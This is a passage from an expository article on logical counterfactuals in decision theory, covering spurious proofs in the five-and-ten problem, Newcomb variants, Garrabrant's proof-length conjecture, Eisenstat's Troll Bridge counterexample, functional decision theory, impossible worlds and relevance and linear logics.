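2. ZFC proves that PA is sound. It can therefore prove, without running the agent, that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
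3. So ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent takes one box.
4. The agent looks for an action that yields $1,001,000, the most anyone could get. It finds no such proof, because it would act on the proof and make it false.
5. It then finds the proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. The predictor proves this and fills the box.

The other case swaps the theories, so the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to the limit and the agent searches through all proofs in PA. This time PA can prove what the predictor does by checking its run. If the large box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the large box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the large box yields nothing, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes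 both boxes whether the large box is full or empty. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor. The agent does worse because PA proves that the large box is empty, so the best outcome it can prove is $1,000. Every implication it acts on is true, and it receives $1,000, as proved.

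A stronger theory does not always remove the difficulty. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* examines an agent that strengthens its theory during the search, adding at each stage the axiom that the previous theory is consistent, so that later stages can rely on the consistency of earlier ones. Even a much stronger theory cannot always predict what this agent does, and in some universes where a predictor's theory is strong enough, the agent still does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

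A commenter on the Newcomb version suggested that the agent might be right to take both boxes, since its theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. But the commenter worried that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. If PA had proved neither, the agent would at least not have assigned a wrong value to taking one box.

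## Whether proof length separates real consequences from spurious ones

Best-first search leads the agent to a good choice, but it doesn't show which provable implications describe real consequences. Proof length is one possible test. The genuine proof that taking the $10 yields 10 needs only the universe's code, while a spurious proof that it yields 0 has to work through how the agent decides. One might therefore expect real consequences to have shorter proofs than spurious ones.

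### Short proofs first

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent with no default bill. It looks for any proofs about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the action with the higher value. This works in the plain five-and-ten problem because the non-spurious proofs about both bills are very short.

The method runs into trouble when the honest proof is long. Slepnev had described how this can happen in his 2012 post as cousin_it. With the two bills, his modified universe looks like this:

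```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    carry out a long computation
    return 10
```

The payoffs are the same as before, but an honest proof about the $10 now has to cover the computation. The spurious proof stays about as long as it was. It shows that the agent takes the $5, in which case the universe never reaches the computation. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof is the shorter of the two. (The computation must have no shortcut. PA can prove in a few lines that a loop counting to a billion will end.)

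Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof in such a universe will be spurious, but they do not derive this for a particular agent. A derivation would have to show that PA can prove which proof the search reaches first, the same requirement that complicated Benson-Tilsen's argument.

Slepnev added that if the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the $5 is the right choice, but the agent may take it because of the spurious proof. Its behaviour would then not reveal the flaw in its reasoning.

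### Garrabrant's conjecture

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant proposed comparing the lengths of two proofs. Let φ and ψ be sentences, such as "A = 10" and "U = 10". He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ.

The conjecture gives a more cautious result for the modified universe. It applies only when φ leads easily to ψ and leads to ¬ψ with much more difficulty or not at all. Once PA has a short proof of A ≠ 10, it can prove both A = 10 → U = 10 and A = 10 → U ≠ 10 in another line or two. Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture doesn't identify either implication as a real consequence.

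Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. "Much shorter" could mean half as long. Nobody had a definition of "genuine counterfactual consequence", so he relied on examples. In Newcomb's problem, "the large box is empty" should be a consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who never takes both. He also did not specify a proof system. He wanted to exclude cases where PA cannot prove φ → ¬ψ but a stronger theory proves it quickly, and people reject ψ because of that quick proof.

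The workshop's participants expected to refute the conjecture easily. After several failed attempts they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat, another researcher working on these problems, found a counterexample soon afterwards. He gives a simplified form of it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
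def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10": return 1
    return 2
```

Action 2 clearly yields 5, so the agent only needs to find out whether action 1 provably yields 10. PA is in fact consistent, so it seems that the agent would get 10 by taking action 1. But PA proves A = 1 → U = 0:

1. Suppose that A = 1.
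2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, and the agent's code then gives action 1. So PA also proves A = 1.
4. From these two results, PA proves U = 10. According to the universe's code, U can be 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.
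6. The universe pays 0 for action 1 if PA is inconsistent. So U = 0.

PA can carry out every step, including the proof of Gödel's theorem, so it proves that if the agent takes action 1, the agent gets nothing. Since PA is sound, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If it took action 1, its search would have succeeded, and PA would have proved two different payoffs for an action the agent really takes.

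In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, PA refutes A = 10 and can therefore prove that A = 10 implies any payoff. Here PA cannot refute A = 1, because in a nonstandard model of PA where "PA is inconsistent" holds, the agent's search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The same model shows that PA cannot prove A = 1 → U ≠ 0.

So A = 1 → U = 0 has a proof, while A = 1 → U ≠ 0 has no proof of any length. However "much shorter" is defined, the conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

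The example also works when A = 1 → U = 0 and A = 1 → U ≠ 0 both have proofs. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some large length, PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its computation, so it proves A ≠ 1 and hence A = 1 → U ≠ 0. Any proof of A = 1 → U ≠ 0 must be long, because "U ≠ 0" amounts to "U = 10" for action 1, and a short proof would have made the agent's search succeed. The proof of A = 1 → U = 0 stays short because it describes the search without carrying it out.

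### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Both verdicts seem wrong as counterfactuals. Whether PA is consistent is a fact of mathematics, and it seems absurd that a program could change it by returning 1 instead of 2. Someone unsure what to imagine in such a case might give some probability to each payoff, but as Eisenstat points out, it would be surprising if a correct account of counterfactuals were certain of the less plausible payoff.

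He locates the error in step 2. The success of the search would cause the agent to take action 1, and the step infers that cause from the action. The inference is valid, but people don't work out an action's effects this way. Causal reasoning avoids such steps by cutting an action off from its causes and tracing only its effects. Eisenstat complains that nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

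One response is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, so we expect the agent to get 10, but a reasoner confined to PA does not know this. Eisenstat considered this defence but was not satisfied. A reasoner that merely lacks this knowledge should have no answer about action 1, but PA proves a specific but wrong answer.

Banning all backward reasoning would be too drastic. One reader defended the conjecture because short inferences from an action to the facts behind it seem necessary for dealing with logically related programs, such as a predictor that is not an exact copy of the agent. The critics have no rule that keeps these inferences and excludes step 2.

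### A second attempt

Eisenstat's example resembles the cases Garrabrant wanted to exclude by leaving the proof system unspecified. A theory that includes the axiom "PA is consistent" can quickly prove A = 1 → U = 10. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* uses this idea, from a later MIRI workshop, to build a new version of the conjecture.

The new version adds the action and the facts to be held fixed to PA as axioms, then compares the lengths of the proofs of each outcome. These axioms may contradict each other, in which case every statement is provable, but some have much shorter proofs than others. Each statement gets a score, which is close to 1 if the statement has a short proof and its negation has only a much longer one.

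In Eisenstat's example, the axioms are now "PA is consistent" and A = 1. From these, U = 10 follows in a few lines from the universe's code. The shortest known proof of U = 0 uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and is much longer. So U = 10 correctly gets a score near 1.

The scores also match some mathematical intuitions. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, so a mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if the theorem were false before reaching a contradiction. If a premise has a very short refutation, every statement and its negation have short proofs from it, and no score can get close to 0 or 1. But mathematicians reasoned quite coherently with naive set theory before Russell found the short contradiction in it, and the scores do not capture this.

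Eisenstat found a counterexample to the new version too. In a comment on *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he said there was "nothing deep" about it, since it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. Slepnev's long computation had exposed the same weakness. A proof can be long because it reasons backwards through the agent's decision or because the world takes a lot of work to compute, and its length does not show which reason applies.

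### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's example became better known as the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a river. It can use a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic, and being on the bridge at the time is worth −10. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

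```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == cross implies U() == 10": return cross
    return stream
```

This is the earlier example with different payoffs, so the same derivation applies. The usual argument uses Löb's theorem directly. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the agent crosses.
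2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

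The agent wades through the stream, although PA is consistent and the bridge would have held.

An early objection was that the result depends on the agent's code, particularly on what the agent does when its search fails. A small change to the code can reverse the result. Suppose that the agent first checks whether PA proves that wading through the stream yields 10, and wades if it does. If PA were inconsistent, this check would succeed and the agent would wade. PA can therefore prove that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent, and so that crossing yields 10. The first check fails, because it could succeed only if PA proved that the agent crosses, and the agent would then wade, contradicting that proof. The second check, whether PA proves that crossing yields 10, succeeds, and the agent crosses safely.

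Defenders of the example reply that it is worrying if an agent's sensible behavior depends on such a detail. They also argue that one can redesign the troll for the new agent, since the troll's general policy is to punish crossing for a bad reason, whatever form that takes in a given program.

### Whether the agent is wrong to refuse

The agent's refusal to cross is easy to defend in the logical version, because the agent acts only on proofs, the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Critics object instead to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure.

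One reader found even the certainty reasonable. On this reader's argument, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross.

The reply to this reader used a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But usually only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would bungle the next three moves. It would be silly to reject the winning move for that reason. The reader answered that a player who has reason to doubt their skill that day should avoid moves that demand it. The person who gave the example conceded this and narrowed the complaint to the circular case, where the move looks bad only because whoever makes it must be a bad player, and they must be a bad player only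 because the move is bad.

Another commenter suggested that the agent's reasoning is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. An agent that is still deciding should consider only what crossing would cause. Eisenstat gives the same diagnosis, but it doesn't explain how a program could distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

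### Troll Bridge with probabilities

An agent that can weigh risks has less excuse for refusing. Suppose that it assigns probabilities to statements, giving 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. It follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule:

```
def A():
    if P(cross) == 0:  return cross
    if P(stream) == 0: return stream
    return the action with the higher expected utility
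           (if they are tied, stream)
```

The expected utilities are conditional on the action, and the first two lines prevent division by zero when computing them. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent gives Q a probability of 1. If it gives crossing any probability above 0, it therefore expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so it would not cross for the sake of expected utility.
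3. So it must have crossed because of the first line. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. PA can prove that if Q is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it wades. But the first line never makes it cross, and if it had crossed because it expected to gain, it would have got 10.

A sensible agent might allow a small probability ε that it would cross for the bad reason. Crossing would then be worth 10(1 − ε) − 10ε, or 10 − 20ε, which is better than the stream whenever ε is below one half. The agent in the example doesn't make this calculation. It has a proof that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it would refuse even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit.

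*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats a problem as a real Troll Bridge problem when the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at the start. There would be nothing odd about an agent that stayed off the bridge because it thought PA was probably inconsistent. The post compares the Troll Bridge agent with a simple learning program that tries actions at random. A troll punishes this program for every random crossing, but if the program starts out optimistic, it crosses on purpose, gets 10 and keeps crossing. A harsher troll could punish anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings, but then nobody could ever get 10, and staying away would be sensible.

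The result resembles a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, faulty logic corresponds to the lesion and crossing corresponds to smoking. The agent avoids the bridge because crossing would be evidence of faulty logic, even though crossing would not cause the fault.

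One reader argued that the proof fails for real reasoners because they do not know everything that PA proves. If "provable" means provable in PA, the agent may not have found the proof of Q, so step 2 does not follow. If it means that the agent has found a proof, only finitely many sentences are provable, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. The reply was that versions of the theorem hold for programs with limited searches, as Critch's work shows. But these versions need further assumptions, and a limited search is not guaranteed in general to find the right proof.

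An agent might also avoid the problem because it follows logic only loosely. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that this is unprincipled. Making its beliefs fit logic more closely normally helps an agent, since it leaves fewer ways to lose money on bets, but here it would lead to worse choices.

The chicken rule protects the agent from the ordinary spurious proofs about the $10, but it also gives the agent a reason for crossing that the troll can punish. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* focuses instead on step 2, where a proof that crossing is disastrous forces the agent to expect disaster. An agent whose expectations did not have to follow such proofs could still value crossing at 10 and cross for a good reason. The bridge would then hold, and PA could no longer prove that Q is true if Q is provable. Eisenstat used Troll Bridge to argue for decision theories of this kind, in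 which "if I cross" means something other than adding "I cross" to what the agent already knows.

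## Replacing implication with another conditional

The remedies so far keep material implication and change how the agent searches for proofs or which proofs it acts on. LessWrong contributor Chris Leong thinks the mistake is using material implication at all. In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, he traces spurious counterfactuals to "an attempt to hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if", which lets people reuse existing proof systems. He admires how much one can do this way but finds its limits unsurprising. He expects almost any other formal treatment to avoid the five-and-ten problem by default, so he gives a theory little credit for avoiding it and wants philosophical reasons for adopting it.

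Leong was commenting on someone else's formal model, and the model's author replied that other theories also have trouble with this problem. Evidential decision theory does not use material implication, but an agent that follows it can be certain of taking the $5, which leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined. Causal decision theory values the $10 correctly, but only by assuming something physically impossible. A demon that destroyed the universe whenever a law of physics was broken would make its calculations go wrong, even though no law is ever broken and the demon should make no difference.

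Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, but still thought it hard only for systems with a particular vulnerability. He has a point, since an undefined value is a different failure from a wrong one, and the derivation from Löb's theorem relies on a vacuously true implication. But both failures arise when an agent can know its own action, and it can still know this under a new conditional.

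### Putting the action in by hand

The simplest substitute does without "if" altogether. The agent takes the universe's code, puts a number where the code calls A(), and runs the result:

```
def U(a):
    if a == 10: return 10
    if a == 5:  return 5
```

Suppose that Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for proofs of "U(5) = x and U(10) = y" instead of its two implications. U(5) is 5 and U(10) is 10 whatever the agent does, so the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0 is false. Taking the $5 no longer makes it true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The agent finds no proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $10. If the universe has to carry out a long computation before it pays the $10, the correct proof gets longer, but there is still no spurious proof for the agent to find first.

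Substitution also removes the false certainty in the Troll Bridge problem. With "cross" in place of the agent's action, the universe returns −10 if PA is inconsistent and 10 otherwise. PA is sound, so it cannot prove that the result is −10. It cannot prove that the result is 10 either. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore still has no reason to cross, but one that weighs probabilities might. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions that, more generally, an agent can easily cross by using any decision theory with its own notion of a counterfactual, whether based on physical or logical causality.

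If the agent has several decisions to make, it can substitute a program rather than a number. The universe then takes a program as its input, and the agent considers modified versions of itself that make a fixed choice in one situation and otherwise run its usual code. Suppose the agent first names a bill and then picks one up, and may keep it only if the two match. To evaluate naming the $10, the agent considers a version of itself that always names the $10. When this version has to pick up a bill, it runs the usual code, which considers two further versions with both choices fixed. Their payoffs are easy to prove because they don't depend on a proof search.

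The difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where Slepnev's program calls agent() twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. The result depends on which calls the agent replaces. In the table, L is the amount the predictor has put in the large box.

| Calls replaced | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| only the choice | L | L + 1,000 |
| the prediction and the choice | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

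If the agent replaces only the choice, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor's call, which the agent did not replace, returns the same answer, so the large box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

Replacing only the choice amounts to causal decision theory. Judea Pearl's standard formalization starts with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one removes the arrows leading into it, sets its value directly, and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. Pearl calls this operation *do*. It solves the five-and-ten problem but loses some of what proof-based agents were meant to achieve.

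The same thing can happen when programs read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might face an opponent that cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. The agent tests one version of itself that always cooperates and another that always defects. Neither version's action depends on anything, so the opponent defects against both. The agent concludes that it should defect, and both players do worse than if they had cooperated.

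Replacing every call gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, but only if someone has already found every place where the world depends on the agent. In Nesov's version, where the predictor runs a differently written program, there is no second call to replace.

### A node for the algorithm

One can also keep Pearl's method but intervene on a different node. Updateless decision theory treats an agent as setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider a *logical graph*, in which the algorithm A() has its own node, with arrows to every event that results from running it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, arrows lead from A() to both players' actions. Intervening on this node changes both actions together, so the agent cooperates.

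*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this into a general theory, FDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. When two physical systems compute the same function, like Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both *subjunctively depend* on it. This would hold even if humans had built one calculator and aliens the other. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

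They work through Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If the agent sets its function's output to "one box", the large box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it sets the output to "both boxes", the probability falls to 0.01 and the expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent takes one box.

The graph gives a different answer in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision function. Changing the function's output does not change the probability of cancer, so the agent smokes. Neither causal decision theory nor the standard form of evidential decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking.

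In the five-and-ten problem, the graph is a single chain from the function to the action to the money. Setting the function's output to $10 yields 10, even if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, because the operation overwrites the old value instead of conditioning on an event of probability 0. The operation also blocks the informal argument for taking the smaller bill. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rational agent who picks up a $1 bill and leaves a $100 bill. Anyone who learned of this might suspect that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if an agent who took the $100 had taken the $1 instead, she would have been poorer, because her choice does not affect whether such a stranger is there.

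FDT requires a graph of logical dependencies as part of its input. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if it were true, but they do not know how to define one. Such an operator could compute, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

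Soares and Fallenstein had already described why these graphs are hard to build. A causal graph needs a single node for the agent's action, although the agent is a collection of transistors and might be spread over several machines. A logical graph must also separate the algorithm from the hardware that runs it, and recognise the same algorithm even when it is disguised or written in another programming language. It must represent imperfect copies too. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should make the opponent's action depend on both the agent's algorithm and a random event.

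Even if the graph has all the right nodes, it is unclear how a change in one should affect the others. If the agent's algorithm returned something else, a program that copies the agent would clearly change too. The effect is less clear for a program that doesn't refer to the agent but usually gives the same output, or for another agent that relies on a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein observe that anyone who could answer such questions would not need a graph. The environment is an algorithm that contains the agent, so one could ask directly how the environment's output would change. Their candidate method was proof-based UDT, which brings back material implication.

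Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's function had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because they do not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may have worked out its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein give an example closer to the agent's situation, which is that much of the internet's cryptography would fail if P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about computation, were false. This still seems sensible to say after someone proves the conjecture, although its negation would then imply everything in classical logic.

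### Forgetting the choice

Leong (2019) thinks that FDT still builds its counterfactuals out of a contradiction, namely that a function returns b when it really returns a. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he proposes using only consistent descriptions of the world, which he calls *raw counterfactuals*. If the agent's knowledge allows only one such description, the agent should set some of that knowledge aside until there are several to compare.

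In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximises money can only be one that takes the $10, so there is nothing left to decide. Leong has it forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p describes a possible agent, and the expected payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest when p is 0, so the agent should take the $10. Leong sees no drawback here, because the agent can value the bills without knowing that it maximises money. He describes the chicken rule as a trick for acting as if one had forgotten without actually forgetting.

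Forgetting can lead an agent to choose badly when it has later choices to make. In an example based on Leong's, an agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem and is then offered a second choice. If it took one box, it may choose between $1,000 and $2,000. If it took both, it may choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that will choose sensibly later should take both boxes now, but if it has forgotten that it maximises money, it cannot tell what taking both will lead to. Leong proposes comparing complete plans that cover all three possible decisions.

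His scheme also replaces one function with another. To work out what would happen if the agent's function f returned b, it finds a similar function that does return b and substitutes it for f in every process that depends on f. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?" and concluded that it gains nothing. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's actual function. To keep the prediction consistent with its action, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts this function predicts something else, and it then needs to know how they would all behave if the function had a different output.

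Leong's version also requires a specification of which processes depend on f. It must also include a standard for how similar the replacement must be, which he leaves open. He regards the choice of what to forget as the central question about logical counterfactuals, and calls his own treatment mainly informal.

### The nearest world in which the agent acts differently

The best-known philosophical theory of what "if" means in a counterfactual, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses *possible worlds*, complete ways that things could have been. Some resemble the actual world more than others, and those are nearer to it. Stuart Armstrong's *Who's afraid of impossible worlds?* (2012) introduces the idea to LessWrong with the *Titanic*. "If the *Titanic* had not hit an iceberg, it would not have sunk on its maiden voyage" is true if the ship stays afloat in the nearest world where it misses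 the iceberg. In some worlds it misses the iceberg and a submarine sinks it, but these are further away.

A commenter pointed out that there may be no single nearest world, because worlds could get closer and closer without end. For Lewis, "if C, then D" is true if some world with both C and D is closer than every world with C but not D. It is also true if no possible world has C, and this case makes the theory no help to a deterministic agent, whose program returns its actual output in every possible world. If the program takes the $5, "if A() returned 10, U() would return 10" and "if A() returned 10, U() would return 0" are both vacuously true.

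This is the standard view of counterpossibles. Williamson illustrates it in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with two conditionals that seem to conflict, "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is". Whales are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish, so the standard view counts both conditionals as true.

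An agent could avoid the impossible antecedent by asking about the machine instead of the program. A machine can malfunction, so there are possible worlds in which it hands over the other bill. But the agent is then considering a physical event while holding its algorithm's output fixed everywhere else, and in Newcomb's problem this leads it to take both boxes.

Armstrong describes an extension by the logician Edwin Mares, who adds impossible worlds and ranks them by distance too. In Armstrong's example, an equilateral triangle has a right angle, which Euclidean geometry rules out. If such a triangle existed, it seems right to say that its angles would add up to 270 degrees, but wrong to say that there would be many even primes. These answers follow if a world that breaks the laws of both geometry and arithmetic is further away than one that breaks only the laws of geometry.

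The same idea works for the two bills. Suppose the agent takes the $5, so that the worlds in which A() returns 10 are impossible. In one of them, the universe still follows its code and pays 10. In another, it pays 0, which violates the universe's code as well as the agent's. If more violations mean a greater distance, the world that pays 10 is nearer, and the agent values the $10 correctly.

Newcomb's problem is less clear. If the agent actually takes both boxes, then in an impossible world where it takes one, the predictor's calculation of the agent's output might change with the choice or stay the same. Keeping the calculation the same changes fewer events but makes one function return two different values. Whether that world is nearer depends on whether the measure of distance counts events or functions, which is another form of the question of where to put the node.

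Armstrong acknowledges that nobody has said how to measure the distance, but he considers it progress to have turned an informal problem into a formal one. Wei Dai disagrees that the new problem is formal, because its statement doesn't determine what a correct answer would be, so one still has to rely on intuition and philosophy. He would rather say that someone has found a possible way to solve the original problem.

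### Logics that demand a connection

A more radical approach is to change the logic. Armstrong (2012), in *Paraconsistency and relevance*, suggested this for UDT within weeks of Slepnev's example of a biased proof source. He considers a sentence that comes true if the agent acts on it, much like the one in Slepnev's example: "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields −200". Armstrong proposes using an "if" that requires a connection between its two parts, so that the sentence would no longer confirm itself.

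*Relevance logics* are meant to provide such an "if". They belong to the *paraconsistent* logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In classical logic it does, by the following argument, where P and Q are any two sentences:

```
1. P and not-P     the contradiction
2. P               from 1
3. not-P           from 1
4. P or Q          from 2
5. Q               from 3 and 4
```

If the agent takes the $5, supposing that it takes the $10 creates a contradiction, from which one can derive that it gets nothing. To prevent this, a logic has to reject a step in this derivation or forbid chaining the steps together. Armstrong rejects the disjunctive syllogism, which infers Q from "P or Q" and "not-P". The logic must also stop treating "if P then Q" as true merely because P is false. Several readers pointed out that this is a separate change.

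A later post in the series, *If you can't be right, at least be relevant*, sets out one such logic, with thirteen kinds of axiom and two rules of inference. Its theorems are all provable in classical logic, and it keeps the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". But a proof of Q from the assumption P no longer guarantees that "if P then Q" is a theorem. For example, if Q is provable without assuming P, then P may be irrelevant to Q.

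Defining what counts as a connection is harder. At a minimum, the two sides of a valid implication must have some basic sentence in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that some paradoxical inferences satisfy it. The two sides of the disjunctive syllogism also share a sentence.

The usual models of these logics are also strange, because they evaluate an implication at one world by looking at pairs of other worlds, some of them impossible. One interpretation treats the first world as a channel between two places. "If P then Q" holds on the channel if, whenever the information P is available at one end, Q is available at the other. It is far from obvious how an agent would use this to decide which bill to take.

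The series only suggests a connection between relevance logic and decisions. It gives no agent that reasons in such a logic, and leaves combining the two to others. Combining them may not be straightforward, because actions in the five-and-ten problem are numbers. Suppose that the agent takes the $5, so A() = 5, and then assume that A() = 10. A program has only one output, so 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, and doubling gives 0 = 10. Under the assumption that A() = 10, the universe's code gives U() = 10, so U() = 0. This derives the spurious payoff by ordinary arithmetic, without the disjunctive syllogism. Armstrong himself retells a joke that uses a similar derivation, in which a mathematician proves from 0 = 1 that he is God. Adding 1 gives 1 = 2, and since he and God are two, they are one. A relevance logic would help the agent only if its version of arithmetic blocked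 such derivations but still allowed legitimate ones.

Nesov objected to the whole approach because he regarded the failures of UDT as puzzles to understand rather than obstacles to get around. He thought a workaround was useful only if people understood it better than the original method. He contrasted the approach with Gödel's technique of encoding sentences as numbers, which made self-reference clearer instead of forbidding it. Armstrong replied that self-reference had caused the problem, so logics designed to avoid its paradoxes were worth examining, though he expected more from conditional probabilities.

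Linear logic has got further, in that someone has used it to model the choice between the bills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006), it treats formulas as resources and restricts two ordinary freedoms, ignoring a premise and using the same premise more than once. An implication can then describe a vending machine, which turns a dollar into a candy bar and keeps the dollar. The model that Leong was commenting on gives the agent two such implications:

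```
Start → End and $5
Start → End and $10
```

The agent has one Start, so it can use one implication but not both. It looks for a proof that ends with as much money as possible and carries out the actions in the proof. The model represents the agent's source code by adding that taking a bill also establishes that the agent's program returns that bill. The agent can therefore learn what its program returns by acting, but cannot derive it beforehand.

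This agent avoids spurious counterfactuals because it acts on the best outcome it can prove, as in best-first search. Linear logic does not protect it, because the model treats facts about programs as ordinary facts, which a proof may use any number of times. If the agent were told in advance that its program returns the $5, it could derive a contradiction from taking the $10, and from that a payoff of a million dollars. It would then take the $10, so what it was told would be false.

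Treating the program's output as a resource would cause trouble in Newcomb's problem, where a proof has to use the output, "one box", twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. The model's author told Leong that the model was mainly meant to show precisely how an agent can have several options while believing that its choice will match the output of a fixed program, rather than to solve the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

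### The slot for the agent

Demski and Garrabrant explain why the five-and-ten problem looks so easy from outside. Someone stating the problem describes the universe first, then supplies an agent, and can try another if that agent does badly. This requires already having divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, which they consider "most of the work". Substitution uses this hole directly, and a logical graph marks it with a node. An agent inside the world has to make the division itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe the five-and-ten problem as one of cutting a single "you-shaped" piece out of the world, whereas in Newcomb's problem several pieces are roughly that shape.

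They take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that people are misled by how they set up decision problems. But they think calling counterfactuals subjective inventions would not remove the mystery, since intelligent agents do something in the real world that lets them make decisions. A person who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and think "I'd have to be blind!", but they still see that the $5 is the worse choice. The formal agent's expectations about taking the $10 may be no more absurd than that thought, but they lead the agent to take the $5.

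Demski and Garrabrant study the puzzle because it exposes a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, not because they expect future machines to get into trouble by deducing their own actions. The confusion remains even when an agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money.

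## Replacing proofs with probabilities

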